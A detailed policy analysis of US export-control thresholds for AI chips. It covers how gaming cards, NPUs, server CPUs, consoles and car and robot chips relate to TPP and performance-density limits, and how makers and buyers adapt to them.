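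The Ozaki scheme was about as accurate as ordinary FP64 for most of the matrices that Świrydowicz and colleagues tried. They then multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. FP64 units gave the same answer as before, but the Ozaki scheme lost accuracy as the powers grew, and by about 2³⁴ even the overall size of the result was visibly wrong. The scheme also needs 100 to 120 GB of memory in total when the three matrices, with 40,960 rows each, take up only 37.5 GB.

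The main limitation is that the scheme only multiplies matrices. Large matrix multiplications were not the dominant work in ten of the eleven scientific programs and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined. They work for AMD and recommend its MI430X by name, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they also cite the supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka, who argues that 8-bit units can replace FP64 hardware much more widely.

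FP64 speed still matters for much scientific code, even though many simulations are now limited more by memory access than by arithmetic. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that, of 131 pieces of scientific code they measured, FP64 speed would limit about 50 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. Laboratories therefore need chips with fast FP64 units, and restricting those chips would set them back.

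When deciding on an exemption, the regulator would have to count only operations performed by FP64 units built into the chip, and preferably only by ordinary ones. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 33 trillion FP64 operations per second, but at 200 trillion for matrix multiplication when software of this kind emulates FP64. Counting the second figure would raise Rubin's ratio from 0.8 to 5 percent without a change to the chip.

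Emulating FP64 arithmetic on 8-bit integer units also weakens controls aimed at weapons simulation. Nvidia cut the H800's FP64 speed but kept its 8-bit integer units, which perform 1,979 trillion operations per second. If each FP64 multiplication takes 16 integer multiplications, these units could in theory deliver up to 124 trillion FP64 operations per second, nearly twice the speed of the H100's FP64 matrix units. The cut still slows the many simulations that do little matrix multiplication.

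### Adding FP64 units to qualify

A designer could add FP64 units to an AI chip just to raise its ratio, but reaching a threshold of 10 percent would take a lot of chip area. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. FP64 keeps 53 binary digits and a common 16-bit format keeps 11, so one FP64 multiplier needs about 23 times the area of a 16-bit one. If the circuits were separate, the FP64 multipliers needed to reach 10 percent would take up more than twice the area of the 16-bit ones. A designer could save space by building large multipliers that split into small ones.

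At a threshold of 1 percent, the extra multipliers would take up only about a quarter of the area of the 16-bit ones and use little power when idle. Under the US rules, the added area would lower the chip's performance density. The multipliers wouldn't raise its TPP, because FP64 sets the TPP only when the ratio is above 25 percent.

It would be much cheaper to slow the AI arithmetic instead. The H20 performs about 1 trillion FP64 operations per second and 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a ratio of 0.7 percent. It uses the same die design as the H100, so it already has the FP64 circuits. If Nvidia sold a version with all of them switched on, its ordinary FP64 ratio would be 23 percent, almost as high as the MI430X's. That chip would look scientific by this measure but keep the memory bandwidth that lets the H20 beat the H100 at some kinds of text generation.

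A regulator could stop this by also setting a fixed limit on exempt chips' memory bandwidth. But any limit low enough to restrict the H20, at 4,000 GB per second, would also restrict the MI430X, at 23,300.

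## Gaming graphics cards and the data centre test

The RTX 4090 gaming card has almost twice the throughput of the L40 data-centre card, so a throughput limit low enough to restrict the L40 would restrict the RTX 4090 too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore exempts gaming cards partly by their intended market. Nvidia has twice cut the AI speed of its top gaming card to keep selling it in China, and the second cut left the graphics hardware intact.

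### How the rules treat a gaming chip

The exemption is in a note to entry 3A090. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's wording, the entry doesn't cover chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. A chip designed for games but also marketed for servers does not qualify. The note was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

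The note applies to products, so two cards with the same die design can be treated differently. The L40 has a TPP of about 2,900 and falls under 3A090 because Nvidia sells it for servers. In January 2024 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5880 Ada, a workstation card with the same die design and 48 GB of memory as the L40. Its TPP is about 4,430, roughly 50% higher than the L40's, but it is exempt because workstations aren't data centres.

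An exporter of an exempt chip files nothing with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the exporter can use Notified Advanced Computing, a licence exception with a 25-day notification procedure that BIS created in October 2023. In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two. Exporters must still notify BIS of exports to China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters there, but not of exports to the other countries on the control list.

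The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said little about how it judges marketing. In its guidance, it tells exporters to submit a datasheet or other document showing how the chip is designed and marketed, particularly whether it is for data centres or consumers. BIS doesn't list the features that count or say how to treat markets in between, such as workstations. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) points out that the guidance isn't binding. A company that wants more certainty can ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

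Companies also asked BIS for a list of eligible chips. BIS refused, because its approval doesn't depend on the chip alone. Morgan Lewis warned that this makes it hard for companies to plan future business.

The notification procedure works better for a film studio buying 200 cards than for a shop buying cards to resell. Each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. The exporter also needs a written purchase order, according to Duffy, Slack and Coval, in *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Gaming cards usually reach their owners through distributors and retailers, so nobody knows the final buyer when the cards leave the factory. This is probably one reason Nvidia redesigned the RTX 4090 for China instead of notifying BIS of each sale.

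The procedure also covers only shipments into the country. A company in China that has lawfully received an RTX 4090 can pass it on to another company there without notifying BIS, although the exception doesn't allow transfers to prohibited users.

### The RTX 4090D: fewer processor blocks

The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285, 10 percent over the limit. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China.

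The chip consists of identical blocks, each with 128 general-purpose cores and four matrix units. Nvidia left 128 blocks working in the RTX 4090 and 114 in the RTX 4090D. This reduced the cores from 16,384 to 14,592 and the matrix units from 512 to 456, a cut of 11 percent. The RTX 4090D's TPP was about 4,707.

Little else changed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* lists the same clock speeds and 24 GB of memory as the RTX 4090, with a power limit of 425 watts instead of 450. The price of 12,999 yuan (about $1,835) matched the RTX 4090's launch price in China. Nvidia told The Register that the new card was about 5 percent slower in 4K games. The slowdown is smaller than the 11 percent cut because games also depend on things that stayed the same, such as memory bandwidth.

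Overclocking, which means running a chip faster than its rated speed, could undo the cut. The RTX 4090D has a rated maximum of 2.52 GHz, and raising that by only 2 percent, to 2.57 GHz, would bring its TPP to 4,800. HotHardware reported that the card's overclocking was restricted, even on a high-end version from MSI, but Nvidia told The Register that owners could overclock it like any other GeForce card. Both accounts may be correct if Nvidia allowed some overclocking but less than usual.

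BIS uses a card's rated speed, but many gaming cards automatically run somewhat faster when they are cool enough. An RTX 4090D can therefore be exempt based on its rated speed and still exceed the limit in use.

Peddie objected in *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*, when the card came out, that a buyer can also make up for slower cards by buying more of them. Nine RTX 4090Ds have slightly more total throughput than eight RTX 4090s. The ninth card costs money, uses electricity and adds some communication between cards, but would hardly deter a data centre that could afford the first eight. The 11 percent cut in each card's throughput therefore does more to uphold the threshold than to limit a determined buyer.

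### The RTX 5090D: slower matrix arithmetic

Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 together with a version for China, the RTX 5090D. Nvidia advertises AI speeds of 3,352 and 2,375 trillion operations per second for the two cards. Both figures are for sparse matrices of 4-bit numbers, so they have to be halved before multiplying by the bit length:

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

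RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

| Card | Cores | Advertised AI speed, sparse, trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 16,384 | 1,321 at 8 bits | About 5,285 | 24 |
| RTX 4090D | 14,592 | 1,177 at 8 bits | About 4,707 | 24 |
| RTX 5090 | 21,760 | 3,352 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 32 |
| RTX 5090D | 21,760 | 2,375 at 4 bits | 4,750 | 32 |

For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia kept all the RTX 5090's cores and slowed only the matrix arithmetic, by 29 percent. If it had disabled whole blocks of cores again, it would have had to switch off 49 of the 170. That would have left about 15,500 cores, fewer than in the RTX 4090 from 2022, and Chinese gamers would have noticed. Early reviews found the RTX 5090D about as fast in games as the RTX 5090.

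Nvidia could meet the TPP limit without slowing games because TPP counts only multiply-accumulates, which these cards perform fastest on their matrix units. If BIS had limited general graphics performance instead, Nvidia would have had to slow games to comply.

The RTX 5090D also kept the full memory bandwidth of the RTX 5090, unlike the later RTX 5090D V2. With the earlier example model of 16 GB, the RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D can therefore each generate at most 112 tokens per second for one user. The RTX 5090D's reduced processing power slows training and the reading of long prompts but does not affect this kind of text generation.

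Slowing the matrix units is a safe way to comply only if owners can't restore their full speed. If a software change could do so, the RTX 5090D would have a TPP of 6,704 under a strict reading of the rules.

### Gaming cards in AI servers

Gaming cards attract AI companies because of their price. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimates in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offers three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money.

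Gaming cards are awkward to use in servers. Most top models are three or more slots wide, and their open fans blow hot air at the neighbouring card. Nvidia's driver licence has also prohibited using its gaming cards in data centres since 2017, so a company that does so can't count on support or a warranty. IAPS thinks a buyer willing to do substantial engineering work could manage these problems.

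Chinese workshops have made a business of adapting gaming cards for servers. Press reports from late 2023 describe factories that took RTX 4090s apart and put the chips on narrower boards with coolers suited to servers. Other workshops added memory. By mid-2024 AutoDL, a Chinese company that rents out computing power, was offering RTX 4090Ds with 48 GB, twice what Nvidia installed.

Doubling a card's memory can more than double the number of conversations it can hold. The example model takes up 16 GB, which leaves 8 GB free on a standard RTX 4090D, enough for eight conversations of 8,000 tokens. A 48 GB card has room for 32 such conversations. It can also hold a model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits per weight, which takes up 35 GB and doesn't fit on the standard card. Adding memory doesn't change the card's TPP or memory bandwidth, so a rebuilt card would pass the same tests as a standard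 one.

IAPS concludes from such reports that Chinese companies and laboratories are probably using gaming cards for small or moderate AI work, and mentions resellers who stockpile rebuilt cards. Rental offers and photographs of workshops show that the trade exists, but not how many cards have gone from gamers' shops to servers.

Nvidia has its own reason to keep gaming cards out of data centres, because it loses a much more expensive sale whenever one replaces an accelerator. Regulators can therefore expect some help from Nvidia. IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product that US companies could sell to AI developers in China. That has become more likely since Nvidia stopped shipping H200 accelerators in November 2026.

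IAPS also recommends that makers void warranties and refuse support for cards they suspect are in data centres. This might deter an ordinary company, but it would hardly matter to a buyer of rebuilt cards, because rebuilding a card normally voids its warranty. Closer checks on distributors seem more promising, since workshops that rebuild cards need to get them in bulk.

### The mining limiter of 2021

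Nvidia has tried before to make a gaming card slow at one task. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because people were buying so many to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned Ethereum by having their cards repeat a certain calculation continuously. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect this calculation and run it at about half speed, while running games normally. At the same time it launched a separate line of cards for miners, and in May it extended the limiter to new units of several faster gaming cards.

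Nvidia said the driver, the card's firmware (its built-in software) and the chip checked one another, so that nobody could remove the limit on mining speed. A month after the announcement, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lacked the limit and restored full mining speed on some systems. By August 2021, developers of mining software had recovered about 70 percent of full speed on other cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most models. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining.

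The limiter therefore reduced mining speed for over a year, though the reduction shrank over time. It is less clear whether it helped gamers. Shop prices stayed far above Nvidia's list prices throughout 2021, but they might have been even higher without the limiter. Miners could also switch to some other cryptocurrencies, which the cards mined at full speed.

A similar limiter for AI would be harder to build. Ethereum mining was a single fixed calculation that software could recognise, while AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications, which games also use to sharpen images. Developers could rearrange those multiplications in many ways to avoid detection, and they would have at least as much reason to try as the miners did.

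Slowing all matrix arithmetic, as Nvidia did on the RTX 5090D, avoids the need to recognise particular workloads. Nvidia has long slowed matrix arithmetic in a similar way on its other gaming cards. In training, a chip usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits for accuracy. The RTX 4090 does this at 165 trillion operations per second, half its speed with a 16-bit total, while Nvidia's workstation card with the same die design is not slowed this way. Nobody appears to have published a way around the limit, perhaps because Nvidia set it in the chip rather than the driver.

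This reduction doesn't lower a card's TPP under US rules, because TPP doesn't depend on the number of bits in the running total. If BIS counted only arithmetic with 32-bit totals, the RTX 4090 would have a TPP of about 2,640 and would have been exempt without any change.

### Exemptions by declared use

A government can also exempt a chip based on the buyer's stated use, as the US does under its 25 percent tariff of January 2026. The tariff applies to chips within two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, but White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists seven duty-free uses. One is "non-data center consumer electronics applications", including gaming, personal computing, workstations and cars. Another is civil industrial use outside data centres, such as factory robots.

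The tariff gives examples of these uses but doesn't define them or explain how importers should prove them. For other goods whose duty depends on use, such as farm machinery, US customs requires documents showing how the goods were actually used.

In practice, the tariff's consumer exemption applies to almost nothing, because no gaming card or car chip comes near either of the performance bands that the tariff covers. The first band requires a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second, which fits the H200, and the second fits AMD's MI325X. The duty-free uses also include US data centres, so a chip can serve the very purpose that export controls target and still enter free of duty. White & Case infer that the tariff is meant for accelerators that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

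That makes false declarations fairly easy to detect. An importer could save $7,500 by declaring a $30,000 chip for use in a US workstation. But to send the chip on to China, the company would have to apply for an export licence, which would contradict its declaration. An ordinary consumer exemption creates no second document to compare with the declaration, because the importer never reports on the product after selling it.

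The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also included an exemption based on use in its November 2026 rule on remote access. The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

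Recommenders run on the same accelerators as language models, and their software is becoming more similar. In 2024, Meta described a recommender that processes a user's past actions much as a language model processes text. An inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell which a data centre was running. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops language models, has a legitimate need for both.

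The rule also covers later changes of use. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre needs a licence if it moves from a permitted use to providing restricted access above the threshold, even if its operator took no part in the original export. Enforcing this requires someone to notice the change. At 40 percent of full speed, the roughly 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold could train the example model with 8 billion weights in four weeks. An operator might see a long, steady load in its power records, but recommender systems need training too, so the load alone would be weak evidence of a change.

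### Checking a purpose and checking a chip

The tests differ in who provides the evidence and in how long the answer stays true:

| Test | Evidence | How a false answer comes to light | After resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intended market | Datasheets, advertising, design features | Competitors and officials can read the advertising | Result stays the same, whatever the new owner does |
| Buyer's declared use | A statement for each shipment or customer | Inspection, or a conflict with later documents | Declaration may no longer be true |
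| Measured hardware | Datasheet or laboratory test | Another laboratory tests the same model | Result holds unless the owner modifies the chip |

BIS can check which market a maker is targeting much more easily than how buyers use the product. It has to judge each product only once, and a company that wants to sell to many data centres has to advertise to them. But a maker with only a few large customers could sell to them in private meetings and advertise the product only for gaming. Design features are better evidence in that case. For example, a card without fans depends on the airflow in a server and makes little sense in a home PC.

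Declared use is the only one of these tests that can distinguish between buyers of identical chips, for example by allowing a hospital to have an accelerator but refusing one to a weapons laboratory. But the regulator then has to track the chips after they are sold, which is realistic for a few hundred data centres but hopeless for millions of gaming cards. A buyer who lies about a gaming card runs little risk, and an honest buyer may sell it to a workshop two years later.

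A hardware limit does not depend on trusting the buyer, but on its own it either catches gaming cards or misses accelerators. The US note avoids part of this problem by combining a market test with a throughput ceiling. A gaming card that ends up in a server adds at most 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's, although the ceiling does not limit how many cards end up there.

IAPS advises BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now and eventually replace it with a technical one. It recommends waiting because it knew of no technical definition that would have held up against designers trying to get around it. It also asks manufacturers to build gaming cards that differ more clearly from accelerators. The RTX 5090D is a step in that direction, because its slower matrix units have almost no effect on gaming performance. Nvidia made this change only for China,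 and the RTX 5090 it sells elsewhere still has its full AI speed.

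## Neural processing units and other AI hardware in everyday chips

Phones and laptops can also run AI models, though much more slowly than gaming cards. Many have a neural processing unit (NPU), a block of the main chip built for AI arithmetic. No current NPU comes near the US thresholds by itself. But the US formula adds up the computing performance of everything on the chip, and the totals for the fastest laptops, game consoles and robot computers are close to or above a threshold.

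### What an NPU is and why makers add one

An NPU usually has a matrix unit, a vector unit for other repetitive arithmetic and a small scalar unit that controls the program. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) describes this layout in chips from Qualcomm, AMD, Intel and Huawei. A graphics processor runs thousands of threads, each of which can follow its own path through the program, so it needs a lot of circuitry to manage them. An NPU runs only a few threads, and each works on a large block of numbers at once. According to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025), this design needs less control circuitry and delivers high throughput for little power. However, an NPU handles irregular work badly.

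Device makers add NPUs mainly so that AI features can work without a remote server, which keeps data private, shortens delays and allows offline use. Whether an NPU also saves energy depends on the task. Cai, Tian and colleagues (*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, 2026) ran a model with 1.5 billion weights on a OnePlus 15 phone. With Qualcomm's software, the NPU used about half as much energy per token as the GPU to process the prompt, but more than twice as much to generate the answer.

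NPU performance is also a selling point. Microsoft lets PC makers use its Copilot+ label only if the NPU reaches 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS). According to heise's *Snapdragon X2*, only a few generations of AMD and Intel laptop chips reach that speed. Before launching its latest phone chips in September 2026, Qualcomm promoted their NPU as able to run AI agents and models with up to 30 billion weights (Mehta 2026, *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device*).

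A regulator can't exempt NPUs by name alone, because some data-centre chips are also called NPUs. *ReGate* (2025) uses the term for Google's TPU, a data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other chips. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* puts Intel's Gaudi accelerator in the same family of designs as phone NPUs.

### Converting TOPS to TPP

Makers normally advertise an NPU's speed in TOPS at 8 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is that figure times 8. An NPU that just qualifies for Copilot+ has a TPP of 40 × 8, or 320. An NPU would need 200 TOPS to reach the 1,600 threshold and 600 TOPS to reach 4,800.

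| Laptop chip | NPU speed at 8 bits, TOPS | TPP of the NPU alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Arrow Lake (U and H series) | Under 20 | Under 160 |
| Intel Lunar Lake | 40 to 48 | 320 to 384 |
| Intel Panther Lake, 2026 | 50 | 400 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 300 | 50 to 55 | 400 to 440 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 400, 2026 | 60 | 480 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite, 2026 | 80 | 640 |

The TPP of phone chips is harder to determine because Qualcomm usually publishes no TOPS figure for them. Cai and colleagues measured 16 TOPS at 8 bits on the NPU of the Snapdragon 8 Elite, a leading phone chip from 2024, which gives a TPP of about 129. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached 17 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on the next generation, which gives a TPP of 272. The two groups used different tests, so these figures don't show how much the NPU improved in a year.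 Both are also lower bounds on the legal TPP, which is based on the theoretical maximum.

A much lower US threshold does cover phones. Entry 3A991.p, which restricts exports to a few countries for anti-terrorism reasons, starts at 8 TOPS regardless of bit length. At 8 bits that is a TPP of 64, so almost any recent phone with an NPU exceeds it. Because the threshold is so low, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to exempt phones by product type, which it did in 2023 by making these chips eligible for a licence exception for consumer communication devices.

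### Adding up the units on one chip

The US list treats a package with several dies as one integrated circuit, so an NPU's TPP is added to that of the graphics and central processing units, even if each unit is on its own die.

For the Snapdragon 8 Elite, the measurements by Cai and colleagues give about 129 for the NPU's matrix unit, 68 for the graphics processor and at most 25 for everything else. The total is about 220, or 14 percent of the 1,600 threshold. The next Snapdragon phone chips will have a higher total because Qualcomm added new AI circuits to both the NPU and the graphics processor, according to La Rocco in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6*.

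In laptops, the graphics processor often contributes more than the NPU. Intel publishes a combined 8-bit figure for each of its laptop generations:

| Top chip of each generation | Graphics, TOPS | NPU, TOPS | CPU, TOPS | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor Lake, December 2023 | 18 | 11 | 5 | 272 |
| Lunar Lake, September 2024 | 67 | 48 | 5 | 960 |
| Panther Lake, January 2026 | 120 | 50 | 10 | 1,440 |

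Panther Lake's NPU is hardly faster than Lunar Lake's, but the chip's total TPP is 50 percent higher. Another 20 TOPS would raise the chip's TPP to 1,600.

Adding up TOPS before converting to TPP can give the wrong total, because makers sometimes quote speeds in different number formats for different parts of a chip. The graphics processor in AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 performs about 59 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and its NPU performs 50 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives TPPs of about 950 and 400, for a total of 1,350. Adding the speeds first and multiplying by 8 would give only about 870.

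The sum overstates what a laptop can do, since all the units share a battery, a cooling system and memory. A thin laptop can't run them all at full speed for long. A regulator could count only the fastest unit, which would give Panther Lake a TPP of 960. But then an accelerator maker could split its chip into several units and count only one of them.

### Small chips with high performance density

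Panther Lake has three active dies with a total area of roughly 220 mm², so its performance density is about 6.5. That is above both the 5.92 limit and the A100's 6.04, although the A100 has more than three times the TPP. Newer manufacturing processes allow more computation per square millimetre, so even a modest laptop chip can have a higher performance density than an older accelerator.

Two parts of the US rule exempt Panther Lake. The density limits apply only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 1,600, which Panther Lake doesn't reach, and Intel doesn't design or market it for data centres. If its successor reaches 1,600, only the test for data-centre design or marketing will keep it exempt. A production cap that copied the density bands without that test would restrict ordinary laptops.

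Only the TPP floor of 1,600 exempts small server chips. For example, a 100 mm² chip for analysing video in data centres, with a speed of 150 TOPS at 8 bits, would have a TPP of 1,200, less than 8 percent of an H100's. But its density would be 12, so without the floor it would need a full licence for China.

### Server processors and the CSET study

Central processing units (CPUs) run a computer's operating system and general software. BIS probably didn't mean to restrict them, since it included them in its examples for 3A991.p but not for 3A090. However, 3A090 covers any chip that reaches its thresholds, and some server CPUs now do.

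In August 2024 Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love of CSET published an analysis of more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs. They found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need the 25-day notification for export to China, and that Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor might need a full licence. The D1 differs from the others because Tesla built it to train models for its cars. It performs 362 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 5,800.

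CPU designers have added matrix units because sending data to a separate accelerator takes time and makes software harder to write. According to CSET, Alibaba Cloud advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons for some applications. As far as CSET knew, companies used CPUs mainly for inference and not for training new models.

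Makers rarely publish TOPS for CPUs, so CSET calculated the figure:

Operations per second = operations per core per cycle × cores × cycles per second

The last number depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. A Xeon has a guaranteed base clock and a faster boost clock available when conditions allow. CSET used the boost clock for all cores running together if Intel published one, and the base clock otherwise. BIS had not said which to use, although its reliance on theoretical maximums favours the boost clock.

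The choice can change the legal result. Each core in these two Xeons performs 1,024 operations per cycle at 16 bits:

| Processor | Clock | TPP | Approximate density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8592+, 64 cores | Base, 1.9 GHz | 1,992 | 1.3 | Exempt |
| Xeon 8592+, 64 cores | All-core boost, 2.9 GHz | 3,041 | 2.0 | Notification |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | Base, 2.0 GHz | 4,194 | 1.8 | Notification |
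| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | All-core boost, 3.2 GHz | 6,711 | 2.9 | Full licence |

Intel launched the 6980P a month after CSET's study. Xeons often have to slow down during heavy matrix work, so the boost figures are probably higher than a buyer would see in practice.

CSET gives arguments both for and against exempting CPUs. An exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running models, so they could use more of their scarce accelerators to develop new models. Restricting CPUs could push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Loongson and HiSilicon, even if the rules covered only the fastest CPUs. CSET warns that this shift could eventually weaken US leverage and the position of US CPU designers (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2024). China accounted for 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023.

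CSET expects US designers to respond quickly by disabling the matrix or vector units in versions for China. Intel had already disabled a vector feature in its 2021 PC processors, first in the chips' built-in software and later in the hardware. Without its matrix units, the Xeon 8592+ would have a TPP of about 380 at the boost clock and would still run databases and websites as before. The option to disable these units makes a blanket exemption less necessary, though it might not reassure Chinese customers who fear further restrictions.

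An exemption for anything called a CPU would also be easy to exploit. CSET's list of CPUs includes Tesla's D1, a training chip, because it is built from hundreds of small general-purpose cores. A regulator could instead exempt CPUs up to a higher TPP limit, or leave their matrix units out of the exemption. If BIS keeps controlling CPUs, CSET recommends that it explain how to calculate their speed. CSET also recommends checking the rules on licences for processor designs and instruction sets (the basic commands a CPU can execute), since Chinese designers could use them to build their own CPUs.

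### Game consoles

A game console's main chip combines a CPU and a graphics processor. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, from 2020, has a TPP of about 390. Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, from 2024, performs about 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,400. It uses this capacity largely to sharpen images.

The PlayStation's TPP is slightly higher than the H20 accelerator's 2,368. Its performance density, about 8.6 on a die of roughly 280 mm², is three times the H20's. A test based on TPP and density alone would therefore restrict the PlayStation and exempt the H20. Memory bandwidth separates them better, since the console has 576 GB per second and the H20 has 4,000.

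Under the US rules, the PlayStation is exempt because Sony sells it for home use. Game streaming makes this less clear-cut, since Microsoft and Sony both run console hardware in data centres so that customers can play over the internet. The Xbox chip is exempt either way because its TPP is so low. But if Sony designed a PlayStation 5 Pro chip for streaming servers, it would need a full licence to export the chip to China, even if the silicon were the same.

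### Computers for cars and robots

Nvidia uses its Thor design in both cars and robots. It advertises the robot version, Jetson Thor, at 2,070 trillion operations per second for sparse matrices of 4-bit numbers. The dense speed is half that, so the TPP is 1,035 × 4, or 4,140. That is 14 percent below the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres.

Thor has about 1.7 times the TPP of the H20, but its memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second is a fifteenth of the H20's. A car or robot needs a lot of arithmetic to process a steady stream of camera images with little delay, but it rarely has to serve many users at once. Running the example model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, Thor could generate at most 17 tokens per second for one user, compared with 250 on an H20.

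Tesla plans to use the same chips in more places. In August 2025 Elon Musk said the company's AI5 and AI6 chips would be excellent for running models and at least fairly good for training them. Tesla could use them in cars and robots, and put many on one board for a supercomputer. Press reports have put AI5 at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS. If that is a dense 8-bit figure, its TPP would be 16,000 to 20,000, at least as high as an H100's.

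A chip like that is hard to classify by intended market. Tesla doesn't sell its chips separately, so BIS has no datasheet or advertising to read, and the design is meant for data centres as well as cars. Tesla also builds cars in Shanghai and would have to send the chips there. If BIS treated AI5 as a data-centre chip, Tesla would need a full licence to send it. If BIS accepted a separate car version, Tesla could use the notification procedure, but the chips in its cars could be as powerful as those in its data centres.

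Tesla could make a version of its chip for cars with lower arithmetic speed or without the connections that a supercomputer needs. But slowing the chip would make the car worse at driving itself, because a driver-assistance system uses its arithmetic speed far more than a game uses a graphics card's matrix units. Nvidia, by contrast, could slow the RTX 5090D without most gamers noticing.

### When ordinary devices would cross the thresholds

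If a chip's TPP keeps growing at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

Years = log(threshold ÷ current TPP) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Qualcomm's laptop NPU went from 45 to 80 TOPS between 2024 and 2026, according to The Gadgeteer, or about 33 percent growth per year. At that rate, its TPP would rise from 640 to 1,600 in 3.2 years and to 4,800 in 7 years.

The performance of AMD's NPUs has grown less steadily. Local AI Master lists 10 to 16 TOPS for the first generation, 50 for the second and 60 for the 2026 chips. The large jump came in 2024, when Microsoft introduced its 40 TOPS requirement, and growth since then has been about 13 percent per year.

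| Device and what it counts | Latest TPP | Yearly growth assumed | Reaches 1,600 | Reaches 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm laptop, NPU only | 640 | 33% | 2029 | 2033 |
| AMD laptop, NPU only | 480 | 13% | 2036 | 2045 |
| Intel laptop, all units | 1,440 | 36% | Next generation | 2030 |
| Leading phone, all units | About 350 | 33% | 2031 | 2035 |
| PlayStation | 2,400 | None assumed | Since 2024 | If the next model doubles its TPP |
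| Nvidia robot computer | 4,140 | 55% | Since 2025 | Next generation |

The phone estimate starts from the newer NPU measurement plus an allowance for the graphics processor, and uses Qualcomm's growth rate for laptops. The rate for robot computers is the growth from Nvidia's Orin, which had a TPP of about 1,100 in 2022, to Thor. Most of these rates are based on only two generations of chips, so the dates could easily be several years off.

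The gap between Qualcomm and AMD suggests that marketing decisions affect the dates as much as manufacturing technology does. If Microsoft raised its requirement to 100 TOPS, several makers might double their NPU speed within a generation. The dates also depend on number formats, because a laptop chip that ran three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra does, would have a 50 percent higher TPP and reach each threshold about 17 months earlier at Qualcomm's growth rate. Heat and battery life could slow growth, especially in phones.

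Some desktop computers already exceed the lower threshold. Nvidia's GB10, the chip in a small computer the company sells to AI developers, has a TPP of about 2,000. Under the US rules, such products need no notification until they reach 4,800. On these estimates, the first laptops without a separate graphics card would reach that level around 2030.

### What on-device chips can do for AI

Memory bandwidth, rather than TPP, limits how fast phones generate text. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, the OnePlus 15's NPU processed a prompt at about 1,460 tokens per second but generated only 23 per second. The phone's CPU generated 56 per second despite far slower arithmetic, partly because it can read memory faster. With a larger model of about 7 billion weights, the fastest phone they tested generated 17 tokens per second. At 4 bits per weight, that requires reading roughly 60 GB per second,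 about as much as the CPU or graphics processor could read in their memory tests. An NPU with twice the TPP would process prompts faster but generate text at about the same speed.

Qualcomm's models with 30 billion weights are mixtures of experts, like DeepSeek-V3, so they use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses 3 billion, a phone reads 1.5 GB per token at 4 bits per weight and could generate about 40 tokens per second. All 30 billion weights still take up 15 GB, nearly all the memory of a phone with 16 GB.

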